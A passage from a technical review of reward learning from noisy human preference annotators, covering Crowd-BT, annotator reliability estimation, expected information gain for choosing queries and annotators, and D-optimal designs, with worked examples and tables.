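$$\sum_{(A\succ_j B)}\ln\!\big[\eta_j\,\sigma(s_A-s_B)+(1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(s_B-s_A)\big]+\lambda R(s),$$

where the sum runs over all recorded answers, $s_A$ is the score of item A, and $\lambda R(s)$ is the contribution of the imaginary item that keeps the scores finite. They hold the accuracies fixed and optimise the scores, then hold the scores fixed and optimise the accuracies, and alternate. The function can have several peaks, so the result depends on the starting point.

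For the $\beta$ model, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, derive an EM method whose steps have simple formulas. Let $d_i$ be the current reward of the option that annotator $j$ chose in answer $i$ minus the reward of the one they rejected. The new rationality is

$$\beta_j^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\beta_j d_i/2)}{2\beta_j d_i}.$$

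The numerator is positive if the annotator mostly chose options that the current reward ranks higher. Suppose the chosen option is ahead by 2 in one comparison, ahead by 1 in another and behind by 1 in a third. Starting from $\beta=1$, the update gives 0.82, and repeating it with the same rewards converges to 0.76 (own arithmetic). If an annotator never contradicted the current reward, $\beta$ would rise with every repetition, without limit. Shejole and colleagues restrain this growth with a Gaussian prior on $\beta$. They prove that the likelihood rises until the method reaches a stationary point, which need not be the best possible fit.

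The effect of the start depends on how accurate the crowd is. Chen and colleagues repeated their simulation, in which 100 annotators gave 4,000 answers, with crowds of different average accuracy. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average accuracy | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting with everyone perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold comparisons |
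|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 0.667 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.500 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.333 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 0.166 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

Crowd-BT starts by assuming every annotator is perfect, so its first fit is plain Bradley-Terry. Later rounds then reinforce that fit's overall tendency, whether right or wrong. At an average accuracy of 0.5, the first fit put 54.2% of pairs in the right order, and Crowd-BT raised this to 84.9%. With another crowd of the same average accuracy, the first fit could presumably have put most pairs in the wrong order, and Crowd-BT would have ended near 15%. At an average accuracy of 0.333, the first fit already had most pairs in the wrong order, and Crowd-BT made it worse.

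The gold comparisons don't need to measure each annotator's accuracy precisely. If an annotator is right a third of the time, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of 0.21, but five answers from each of 100 annotators are enough to show which direction is right. This adds 500 answers to the 4,000, an eighth more (own arithmetic). Where no expert can supply gold comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged with at least 90% agreement. Any mistake those annotators share would then be treated as a correct answer.

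Shejole and colleagues object that Crowd-BT, unlike their own method, needs gold comparisons to start. In the simulation, Crowd-BT does well without them as long as most annotators are better than guessing. When most annotators answer backwards, both methods would need outside help, because neither can tell from the answers alone which direction of the ranking is correct.

### Updating after every answer

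Refitting the whole model after each answer is slow, and a single best fit doesn't show how uncertain each estimate is. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a Bayesian update that takes constant time. The belief about each item's score is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The belief about annotator $j$'s accuracy is a Beta distribution whose parameters $u_j$ and $v_j$ act like counts of right and wrong answers, so the mean accuracy is $m=u_j/(u_j+v_j)$.

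Suppose annotator $j$ chooses A over B. If $p$ is the learner's prior probability that A is better, the probability after the answer is

$$p'=\frac{mp}{mp+(1-m)(1-p)}.$$

After some simplification, the updates for the means are

$$\mu_A\leftarrow\mu_A+\tau_A^2(p'-p),\qquad \mu_B\leftarrow\mu_B-\tau_B^2(p'-p),\qquad m\leftarrow\frac{u_j+p'}{u_j+v_j+1}.$$

Chen and colleagues approximate $p$ slightly differently for the scores and for the accuracy. The answer counts as a fraction $p'$ of a right answer. Take an annotator with $u=4$ and $v=1$, whose mean accuracy is 0.8, who chooses an option that had only a 30% chance of being better. The answer raises that chance to 63%, so $p'=0.63$. If both variances are 1, the scores each move by 0.33, and the annotator's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.77. With $u=40$ and $v=10$, the scores would move just as far, but the accuracy would fall only to 0.797.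 If each option had started with a 50% chance of being better, $p'$ would equal $m$ and the estimated accuracy would not change (own arithmetic).

An answer that agrees with the current belief also usually reduces the variances of the scores, while a surprising one can increase them. In the example, the surprising answer raises both variances by about 2%, whereas the opposite answer would have cut them by about 12% (own arithmetic).

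Chen and colleagues' update gains speed by storing separate distributions for options and annotators, but this discards the link between them. After a surprising answer, the exact belief would record that either the option is better than it seemed or the annotator is less reliable. Without that link, if later answers show that the option is poor, the update can't go back and lower its estimate of the annotator's reliability or reconsider the annotator's other answers.

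On the reading-difficulty data, this loss cancelled the benefit of modelling annotators. The online version ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly. When fitted to all the answers at their best settings, plain Bradley-Terry also reached 68.2% and Crowd-BT reached 69.8%. The online version still beat TrueSkill, an established online ranking method, which reached 67.2%. A sensible compromise is to use the quick update between queries and refit the model to all the answers from time to time.

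### A test in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's full model to existing preference data. The true answer to each comparison can be that response A is better, that response B is better, or that they tie. EM estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, and the average of its diagonal entries is that annotator's reliability score. The method drops comparisons it infers to be ties and gives the rest a training weight that increases with agreement among reliable annotators. If all five annotators are equally reliable, a 3-to-2 vote gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous one (my calculation, with the method's scaling coefficient set to 1).

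The researchers trained two language models, each with three methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected responses. They used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 identified annotators, and a set of 11,824 disputed comparisons from HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, adding the reliability step to direct preference optimization, the best known of the three methods, raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%. Of the 36 results compared with a baseline, 32 were better and 4 were worse, and the researchers mark 15 of the improvements as statistically significant.

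These gains may not come from identifying reliable people. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12% for an unweighted vote, so it trained on a smaller and less disputed set. Huang and colleagues found that their method did better than discarding the comparisons in which annotators reported the least confidence. However, they did not isolate the effect of individual reliability by testing an otherwise identical model in which all annotators share one confusion matrix. The HelpSteer2 results are even weaker evidence because the dataset has no annotator identities. Its six "annotators" are only positions in the list of annotations, so a high score for the third position doesn't measure any particular person's reliability.

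Huang and colleagues also claim that their reliability scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so that someone who labelled many ambiguous ones would not be unfairly penalised. Their model does not support this, because each entry of the confusion matrix depends only on the annotator and the true answer. Suppose Eve and Finn are equally able, but everyone is right 95% of the time on Eve's comparisons and 65% of the time on Finn's. Even if EM recovered every true answer, it would score Eve at 0.95 and Finn at 0.65. Uncertainty about the true answers would not help Finn either, because a comparison that remains at 50/50 counts as half a right answer, which lowers any good annotator's score.

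The claim is partly true for ties, because the score averages the three diagonal entries equally, so a larger share of true ties does not by itself lower it. The problem remains for comparisons with a clear winner. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses it by adding effects for each item, including its difficulty, to Dawid and Skene's model. In reward learning, the reward gap can account for a comparison's difficulty. Eve and Finn could both have $\beta=1$ if the typical gap was 2.9 in her comparisons and 0.6 in his (own arithmetic), provided that other answers determine those gaps.

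### How choosing queries affects the estimates

Difficulty matters more when the learner chooses which annotator answers each comparison. Suppose the best annotator is right on 90% of ordinary comparisons and 70% of hard ones, and the learner sends them hard comparisons four times out of five. Their overall accuracy will be 74% (own arithmetic), lower than that of a colleague who answers only ordinary comparisons and gets 80% right. An error model that ignores difficulty would rank the colleague higher because the learner sensibly gave the best annotator mostly hard comparisons.

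Adaptive selection also leaves some annotators with very few answers. In MultiPref, most reliability scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, with a few below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attributed these low scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons. Even on gold comparisons, someone with a true accuracy of 0.8 has a 26% chance of getting at most three out of five right and a 33% chance of getting all five right. Among 20 such people, at least one will almost certainly get all five right (own arithmetic). A learner that always asks the annotator with the highest estimated reliability will therefore often pick someone who was lucky.

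Unlucky early answers distort the estimate of an annotator's reliability for longer than lucky ones, because the learner keeps testing people it rates highly and stops asking the others. Suppose an annotator's true accuracy is 0.8, and the learner drops them if they get their first gold question wrong and asks one more if they get it right. Their observed accuracy will average 0.72 (own arithmetic).

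A learner that keeps a full Bayesian belief does not need a special correction for choosing queries based on earlier answers. The rule that picks the next query depends only on recorded answers, so the probability of picking it is the same for every candidate reward and reliability, and it cancels in Bayes' rule. This requires a sound error model and prior, and the learner must keep its uncertainty instead of reducing each annotator to one number. For example, an annotator with Beta parameters 4 and 1 and another with 80 and 20 both have a mean accuracy of 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for the second. A score that uses only the mean would be the same for both, although another answer from the first annotator could teach the learner much more about who is worth asking.

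## Scoring each comparison and annotator by expected information gain

Each round of the selection loop requires a score for every pairing of comparison and annotator, and expected information gain can serve as that score. Because the learner has beliefs about annotators' reliability as well as about rewards, the score can also include the information an answer gives about the annotator. How much weight that information should get depends on how the learner stores its beliefs.

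### Splitting the information in an answer

The direct way to compute the score is to try out each possible answer to each query, update the belief, and measure how far its entropy falls. With 1,000 comparisons and 20 annotators, this takes 40,000 trial updates per round. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid these updates by measuring the entropy of the answer instead of the entropy of the parameters. With annotator $j$'s reliability $\rho_j$ among the parameters, their formula becomes

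$$I(y;\theta,\rho_j)=H(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\rho_j}\big[H(y\mid\theta,\rho_j)\big].$$

$H(y)$ is the learner's uncertainty about what the annotator will answer. The subtracted term measures the annotator's own noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner knew both the reward and the annotator's reliability. The score is high when plausible parameter values give confident but conflicting predictions.

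Maximum entropy sampling, an older method, leaves out the subtracted term. Houlsby and colleagues explain that this is harmless when noise is the same everywhere, but that in classification the learner can keep querying the noisiest cases. The omission would be worse when choosing annotators. Someone who guesses at random gives answers with 1 bit of entropy, the maximum, on every comparison, so the learner would favor guessers.

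The information divides into two parts if we add and subtract the average of $H(y\mid\theta)$, the uncertainty about the answer when the reward is known but the reliability is not:

$$I(y;\theta,\rho_j)=\underbrace{H(y)-\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{reward information } I(y;\theta)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y\mid\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\rho_j}[H(y\mid\theta,\rho_j)]}_{\text{annotator information } I(y;\rho_j\mid\theta)}.$$

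Reward information is what the answer reveals about the reward, given the learner's uncertainty about the annotator. Annotator information is what the answer would reveal about the annotator if the learner already knew the reward. The equation is exact for every error model.

A learner can maximise the total expected information gain or only the gain about the reward. The method of Houlsby and colleagues allows either, because it can average out "nuisance" parameters, which affect the answers but are of no interest in themselves, or learn them too. They had in mind the settings of a statistical model, but an annotator's reliability can be treated the same way.

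When reliability is known, annotator information is zero and the two scores agree. Barnett and colleagues study this setting, and one of their rules picks the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the lowest log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true reward's probability under the belief. The expected log loss equals the expected remaining entropy, so this rule maximises reward information.

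The score also quantifies their point that an error-prone teacher can reveal the size of a gap. If the learner knows that A is better than B but thinks gaps of 0.2 and 2 are equally likely, a flawless annotator's answer gives no information, while an answer from an annotator with $\beta=1$ gives 0.10 bits (own arithmetic). Barnett and colleagues warn against scoring teachers by volume removal, which measures how much of the belief an answer eliminates. A higher $\beta$ always increases the volume removed, even when the resulting belief is no more accurate.

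### A one-step example

Suppose Gita is a new annotator who is equally likely to be 95% or 55% accurate. The learner is considering a comparison whose options are far apart in quality, but it has no idea which is better. (All the arithmetic in this example is my own.)

Gita's average accuracy is 75%, so the reward information is $1-H(0.75)=0.189$ bits. If the learner knew both the better option and her accuracy, her answer would still have an average entropy of $\tfrac12[H(0.95)+H(0.55)]=0.640$ bits. The total information is therefore $1-0.640=0.360$ bits, and the remaining 0.172 bits are annotator information.

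A gold comparison gives no reward information because the better option is already known. The annotator information is again 0.172 bits, so the total is the same. A learner that maximises either reward information or the total will choose the open comparison over the gold one.

The same result holds for other numbers if every comparison has a fixed right answer and each annotator has one accuracy. An annotator's answer then carries the same annotator information on every comparison. Only an open comparison also carries reward information, so neither score ever ranks a gold comparison above an open one.

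The two scores can favour different annotators. Suppose Hugo is known to be 80% accurate. His answer to the open comparison would supply 0.278 bits, all of it about the reward. Gita's answer would supply 0.360 bits in total, but only 0.189 about the reward. A learner that maximises reward information therefore asks Hugo, while one that maximises total information asks Gita. If this is the last query, Hugo is the better choice, because learning about Gita helps only if the learner will use her answers again.

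Ignoring annotator information can also exclude a useful person permanently. Suppose Ivan is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time, because he may have misread the instructions. His average accuracy is 50%, so his reward information is zero on every comparison, and a learner that counts nothing else has no reason to ask him anything. His total information, however, is 0.531 bits. Once it could be established whether he is usually right or usually wrong, his answers would be as useful as those of any 90% accurate annotator.

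A learner that maximises total information will sometimes choose a gold comparison if some comparisons reveal more about the annotator than others. Under the Crowd-BT error model, every annotator is close to guessing when two options are nearly equal, so such comparisons reveal little about the annotator. For Gita, an open comparison with a gap of 0.5 in an unknown direction gives 0.018 bits in total, while a gold comparison with a gap of 5 gives 0.164 bits. The learner would therefore test her with the gold comparison if only close comparisons remained open.

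### What separate beliefs lose

So far, the learner has kept a joint belief about the reward and the annotator. Suppose Gita chooses A in the open comparison. The joint belief is then as follows.

| | Gita is 95% accurate | Gita is 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| B is better | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The probability that A is better has risen to 75%, while the probability that Gita is 95% accurate is still 50%. But the two are linked in the table. If B turns out to be better, Gita is probably the less accurate kind of annotator.

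If an expert later confirms that A is better, the probability that Gita is 95% accurate rises to 63%. If the expert says B, it falls to 10%. Evidence about Gita's accuracy also changes the probability that A is better. If she later passes a gold comparison, that probability rises from 75% to 80%, and if she fails, it drops to 59%.

A learner that stores separate beliefs would keep only "A is better: 75%" and "Gita is 95% accurate: 50%". The expert's verdict would leave its estimate of Gita at 50%, and her gold answer would leave its belief in A at 75%. The joint belief began with 2 bits of entropy and now has 1.640, while the separate beliefs total 1.811. The difference is the 0.172 bits of annotator information, nearly half of what the answer provided. The learner can recover it only by going back to the original answers.

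Storing separate beliefs can also make the score misleading. Houlsby and colleagues raise this kind of problem when comparing their method with the earlier Informative Vector Machine. Their method calculates the information before approximating the updated belief, while the earlier one calculates it afterwards and so counts only what the approximation retains. If a learner scores Gita by the joint formula but then stores separate beliefs, it will choose her over Hugo for her 0.360 bits and keep only 0.189, less than the 0.278 it could have kept from Hugo. The learner would do better to score the beliefs it will actually store.

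A joint belief about the reward and the annotators' reliabilities can require few computing resources. Biyik and colleagues represent their belief about the reward by a set of sampled weight vectors and compute mutual information by averaging over the samples. Their model has no annotator parameters, but one could add them. Given a reward, the belief about each annotator's reliability depends only on that annotator's answers. If every comparison has a fixed right answer, the learner can store two counts per annotator for each sampled reward, the number of answers that would be right under that reward and the number that would be wrong. For 1,000 samples and the 624 annotators in the reading-difficulty data, this is about 1.25 million numbers (own arithmetic), which a laptop can hold easily. The learner must account for uncertainty about the reliabilities when it draws the samples, and must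 redraw or reweight the samples as answers arrive.

### Crowd-BT's weighted score

Chen and colleagues built Crowd-BT's selection rule on its online update, which stores separate beliefs about items and annotators. The rule scores every combination of items A and B and annotator $j$ by

$$S(A,B,j)=\sum_{y}P(y)\Big[D_A^{\,y}+D_B^{\,y}+\gamma\,D_j^{\,y}\Big].$$

The sum runs over the two possible answers, and $P(y)$ is the predicted probability of each. Each $D$ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an answer would move a belief. For item A, if an answer would change the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and the variance from $\tau^2$ to $\tau'^2$,

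$$D_A=\frac12\left[\frac{\tau'^2+(\mu'-\mu)^2}{\tau^2}-1-\ln\frac{\tau'^2}{\tau^2}\right].$$

$D_B$ has the same form, and $D_j$ compares annotator $j$'s Beta distribution before and after the answer. The learner asks the corresponding annotator to compare the highest-scoring pair of items, updates the three beliefs and scores everything again.

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the learner values information about annotators. With $\gamma=0$ the learner ignores this information, and with $\gamma=1$ it uses what Chen and colleagues call the traditional information gain. However, $\gamma=1$ does not give the joint total, because the beliefs are separate. The annotator term counts only what the learner can immediately infer about the annotator from an answer, which is nothing for a 50/50 comparison.

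The table applies both approaches to Gita, using exact mutual information for her two possible accuracies instead of Crowd-BT's Gaussian and Beta approximations. The entries are this report's own calculations, in bits, and each is rounded separately.

| Belief in the favoured option | Reward information | Total, joint belief | Annotator information, separate beliefs | Weighted score, γ = 1 | Weighted score, γ = 5 |
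|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 80% | 0.123 | 0.294 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.355 |
| 95% | 0.037 | 0.209 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.662 |
| 100% (gold) | 0 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.858 |

With separate beliefs, the comparisons that are most informative about the reward are the least informative about Gita. A learner with $\gamma=0$ asks mostly about comparisons near 50/50, and the answers barely change its estimates of the annotators, so it can keep trusting a poor annotator through many wrong answers. In this example, any $\gamma$ above 1.10 makes the gold comparison the best choice, so the learner tests Gita before relying on her. But $\gamma$ affects only the choice of queries, so if Gita fails the test, her earlier answers keep their original weight.

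The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the starting belief about annotators, so a value that worked under one prior may lead to far too much or too little testing under another. In their main simulation, Chen and colleagues started every annotator at Beta(10, 1), a confident belief with a mean accuracy of 91%. If each item's variance is 1, a comparison between two items with equal means then scores 0.264 bits, and a gold comparison with a large gap scores 0.055$\gamma$ bits. The learner selects the gold comparison only if $\gamma$ exceeds 4.8. If annotators start at Beta(2, 1), the scores are 0.041 and 0.197$\gamma$ bits, and the learner selects the gold comparison even at $\gamma=1$ (own arithmetic).

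As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues suggest $\gamma=5$ for a limited budget and $\gamma=10$ for an ample one. They also suggest starting high and halving $\gamma$ after each quarter of the budget, or choosing it by accuracy on gold comparisons if these are available. Without gold comparisons, the learner must test annotators on pairs whose order it has already estimated with confidence. At the start, when all items have equal means, there are no such pairs, and the annotator term is zero everywhere, whatever $\gamma$ is.

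### The best test depends on the error model

An easy gold comparison is good for detecting annotators who answer backwards or at random, but poor for detecting those who only struggle with close calls. Suppose an annotator is equally likely to have a rationality of 0.5 or 2. A comparison with a known reward gap of 2 gives 0.108 bits about which value is right. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.023 bits because both kinds of annotator often err, and a gap of 10 gives only 0.003 bits because both almost always choose the better option (own arithmetic).

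This matters when the annotators are language models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that Crowd-BT's accuracy parameter suits these judges poorly, because they rarely answer backwards but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. The framework instead gives each judge a parameter that works like $\beta$. If that description is right, giving more weight to annotator information under the Crowd-BT model would lead the learner to test judges on obvious comparisons, which nearly all of them get right. Under the $\beta$ model, the same weighting would favour moderately difficult comparisons.

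### What Crowd-BT's experiments found

Chen and colleagues first tested the rule on 100 simulated items. They drew the annotators' true accuracies from a distribution with a mean of 0.667, much lower than the learner's starting estimate of 0.91. With $\gamma=0$, ranking accuracy rose sharply and then declined as more answers came in. Chen and colleagues explain that the learner had not explored the annotators enough and sent many pairs to bad ones. With $\gamma=30$, accuracy rose slowly because the first few hundred queries went mainly to testing annotators. With $\gamma=5$, the learner clearly outperformed random selection.

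$\gamma$ still helped when Chen and colleagues reran the simulation with starting beliefs based on five gold comparisons, so its benefit did not come only from correcting an overly optimistic starting belief. For annotators with a mean accuracy of 0.667, the average height of the accuracy curve over the whole run was 0.755 with $\gamma=0$, 0.809 with $\gamma=5$, 0.795 with $\gamma=10$ and 0.774 with $\gamma=20$. For annotators with a mean accuracy of 0.909, it was almost the same with $\gamma=5$ (0.862) as with $\gamma=0$ (0.866), since there were few bad annotators to find.

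I would not read much into small differences between these values. For a mean accuracy of 0.5, the results were 0.522, 0.675, 0.383 and 0.665 as $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 20. That pattern looks more like chance than a smooth effect of $\gamma$, perhaps because a crowd with no overall tendency to be right can lead the learner towards either the true ranking or its reverse.

The test on human judgments used the 12,728 reading-difficulty comparisons. With all the answers, the best method reached 68.43% accuracy. The table shows how many answers each rule needed to first reach a given share of that accuracy.

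| Share of best accuracy | Pairs ordered correctly | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61.6% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 65.0% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 67.1% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

To reach the 98% level, random selection needed more than five times as many answers as active selection with $\gamma=5$. The benefit of valuing annotator information was smaller and came later. With $\gamma=0$, the learner needed slightly fewer answers to reach the 90% and 95% levels, but 450 more than with $\gamma=5$ to reach 98%. Every count is a multiple of 50, so the difference at 90% may be no more than one measuring step.

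The run with $\gamma=0$ also seems to have declined after reaching the 98% level at 1,850 answers. Chen and colleagues report that the run with the largest weight overtook it after about 3,000 answers. (Their text gives this weight as 50, but their plot and table have 20.) That run did not reach the 98% level until 3,650 answers, so the run with $\gamma=0$ must have been below that level between about 3,000 and 3,650 answers. The simulation showed the same rise and decline.

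The paper's main result, 90% of the best accuracy for about 3% of the labelling cost, is less impressive than it sounds because guessing would order half the pairs correctly. Measured from that 50% baseline, the 61.6% accuracy it reached is only 63% of the way to the best result, while the 98% level is 93% of the way (own arithmetic).

The experiment also does not show how much of the saving came from choosing annotators. The baseline chose both the documents and the annotator at random, while the active rules chose both by score. Chen and colleagues did not test a rule that chose the documents by score and the annotator at random. The annotators were also fairly good, with about half estimated to be perfect, so there was less to gain from telling them apart. If the learner selected from the recorded answers, as the comparison with all 12,728 suggests, the cap of 40 judgments per annotator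 also kept it from relying heavily on any one person, regardless of score.

*An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about too much testing. It warns that choosing the annotator about whom the learner is most uncertain improves the estimates of expertise but slows gains in accuracy, because the learner keeps picking unfamiliar annotators instead of good ones. Its algorithm instead asks the annotator with the highest estimated expertise and gives no value to learning about the others, which is the opposite extreme from a large $\gamma$.

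### Later uses in reward learning

A full search over items and annotators takes a lot of computation. Athalye describes a faster version that sent judges to projects at a hackathon. It used Crowd-BT's information gain to choose each judge's next project in time proportional to the number of projects, which is much less than scoring every pair of projects with every judge would take. It is faster because it gives up the choice of annotator and only picks the next project for a given judge, which is sensible when judges are already present and waiting.

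Recent work on learning from crowds also tends to use information scores to choose either the query or the annotator, but not both. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), several trainers judge whether a simulated agent's actions were right. After each episode, the algorithm uses a form of entropy to select the actions whose optimality is most uncertain and sends them to the crowd. It estimates each trainer's reliability and weights the feedback accordingly, but does not choose which trainer to ask.

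Like Crowd-BT, Erskine and colleagues' algorithm stores separate beliefs about actions and trainers. It also keeps counts of each trainer's positive and negative feedback and refits both sets of beliefs to those counts, so later feedback can change the weight of earlier feedback, which Crowd-BT's online update does not allow. In their preliminary experiments, asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most tasks, including a simulated blood-glucose control task where the method beat the baselines. All the feedback came from simulated trainers, so the experiments don't show how well the reliability estimates would work with human trainers.

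Results with human labels are less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) selects comparisons on which plausible reward models disagree. With error-free synthetic answers, its active method matched or beat the alternatives on most of 12 simulated control tasks, though it did much worse on two. With crowdsourced preference labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

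That failure is consistent with the concern about ignoring annotators, because a comparison may look informative under the assumed noise but provide little information when the annotator is unreliable. However, none of the methods fitted the crowd data well, even with random selection, so the cause may be the labels or the reward models. The experiment did not include an annotator-aware score, and the paper leaves the case of several annotators to future work.

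The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists expected information gain as one possible score for choosing the comparison and annotator together. However, the studies it cites for information gain and related uncertainty scores use them only to choose comparisons. Its example of choosing both uses a D-optimal design, which measures the precision of the reward estimate. The most direct evidence for choosing both by information gain is therefore still the 2013 experiments by Chen and colleagues, which ranked documents rather than training a reward model that must generalise to new responses.

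## Scoring by the precision of the reward estimate

Expected information gain averages over every reward that is still plausible, which takes a lot of computation when the reward has thousands of weights. A score that takes less computation uses a single best estimate of $\theta$ and measures how much more precise one more answer would make it. Statisticians have long used such scores to plan experiments, and the dual method of Liu and colleagues uses one to choose the comparison and the annotator together.

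### Fisher information in two dimensions

Suppose the reward depends on two features of a response, accuracy and brevity. Each candidate $\theta$ is then a point in a plane, with the weight on accuracy on the horizontal axis and the weight on brevity on the vertical axis. After some answers, the plausible candidates fill an ellipse around the best estimate. If the ellipse is long and narrow, the learner knows one combination of the weights well and another badly.

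The Fisher information matrix $H$ describes this ellipse. It is a sum with one term for each answer, and when there are many answers its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimate. Take

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard error is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ for the accuracy weight and $1/\sqrt4=0.5$ for the brevity weight, so the ellipse is five times as tall as it is wide. Its area is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, and here the determinant is 400.

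A D-optimal design maximises this determinant, which minimises the area of the ellipse. One more unit of information about accuracy would raise the determinant to $101\times4=404$ and shrink the area by 0.5%. One more unit about brevity would instead raise it to $100\times5=500$ and shrink the area by 11% (own arithmetic). The criterion therefore favours queries about the weight that is known less precisely.

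Other criteria measure the ellipse differently. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses it to get short confidence intervals for individual scores. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) explains that E-optimality improves the direction with the least information. D-optimality has the practical advantage that its ranking of queries doesn't depend on units, because measuring brevity in characters instead of words multiplies every determinant by the same constant.

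### What one query contributes

Under the $\beta$ model, putting a comparison with feature difference $z$ and reward gap $\Delta=\theta^\top z$ to annotator $j$ adds

$$\beta_j^2\;\sigma'(\beta_j\Delta)\;zz^\top,\qquad \sigma'(x)=\sigma(x)\,[1-\sigma(x)].$$

The outer product $zz^\top$ places all the information from a comparison along the direction $z$, so comparing two responses that differ only in brevity adds no information about accuracy. If the responses are nearly identical, $z$ is close to zero and the comparison adds almost no information.

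The middle factor, $\sigma'(\beta_j\Delta)$, is the slope of the logistic curve. It equals the chance of one answer times the chance of the other, so it is 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to choose either option and close to zero when the answer is almost certain. The factor $\beta_j^2$ appears because a more rational annotator's choice probability responds more strongly to a small change in $\theta$.

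When annotators are identical, the formula scores only the comparisons. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, conclude from it that a good comparison combines a large feature difference with an uncertain outcome. Choosing the comparisons closest to 50/50 ignores the feature difference $z$, so it can use up the labelling budget on pairs of nearly identical responses. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two D-optimal rules, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the best and most stable results. Letting annotators compare responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient.

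To score a query, the learner does not have to compute a new determinant. By a standard identity, the query multiplies $\det H$ by $1+S$, where

$$S(q,j)=\beta_j^2\,\sigma'(\beta_j\hat\Delta)\;z^\top H^{-1}z$$

and $\hat\Delta$ is the gap under the current estimate of $\theta$. The last part, $z^\top H^{-1}z$, is the variance of the estimated gap. The score is thus the learner's uncertainty about the gap multiplied by the sharpness of this annotator's answer.

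This score is closely related to expected information gain. Shen and colleagues point out that the entropy of a Gaussian belief about $\theta$ depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. With such a belief, a query with score $S$ removes about $\tfrac12\log_2(1+S)$ bits of uncertainty about the reward, so a score of 0.25 corresponds to 0.16 bits (own arithmetic). The score does not count information about the annotator, because it treats $\beta_j$ as known.

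The approximation can fail badly while the learner is still unsure of $\theta$, because the slope depends on a single estimated gap. Suppose a gap is equally likely to be $-1$ or $3$, so the best estimate is 1. At a gap of 1, the formula values an annotator with $\beta=2.4$ five times as highly as one with $\beta=6$. But the learner first needs to find out which option is better, and the second annotator's answer gives 0.99 bits of information about that, compared with 0.78 from the first (own arithmetic).

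### The dual algorithm, step by step

Liu and colleagues give each annotator a known $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each category $k$ of prompt. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Compute the feature difference $z$ for every comparison in the pool.
2. Ask an initial set of queries, preferably spread over different kinds of prompt and several annotators, and fit a first estimate $\hat\theta$.
3. Compute $H$ from all the queries so far, using the current $\hat\theta$ for the slopes.
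4. For every comparison and every annotator, compute the determinant that $H$ would have after that query, using the annotator's $\beta$ for the comparison's category.
5. Put the comparison with the highest determinant to the corresponding annotator, breaking ties at random.
6. Refit $\hat\theta$ to all the answers by maximum likelihood, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 also recalculates the contribution of old queries, because a new $\hat\theta$ changes all the estimated gaps. At the start, $H$ may contain no information in some directions, which makes every determinant zero. The algorithm can then add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which shrinks as answers arrive and disappears once $H$ covers all directions.

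Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows, the design approaches the D-optimal design for the true $\theta$. In the limit, the determinant of its information matrix is at least as large as when a learner selects only comparisons or only annotators. The result assumes that $\beta$ is known and that the model of the reward and the errors is correct.

The learner can ask the same query repeatedly, because no step removes a query after it has been asked. A D-optimal design for $d$ weights never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ distinct queries. With five weights that is 15, so an optimal plan for 1,000 answers could ask each of 15 queries about 67 times (own arithmetic). The convergence proof counts each repetition as an independent answer, but a person who gives the same answer every time would add no information after the first.

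Scoring the whole pool and refitting after every answer is slow. The batch version takes the $K$ highest-scoring queries and collects all their answers before updating $\hat\theta$ and $H$. In simulation, this cut the time for 1,000 queries from 1,001 seconds to 28 seconds with $K=50$ and 18 seconds with $K=100$.

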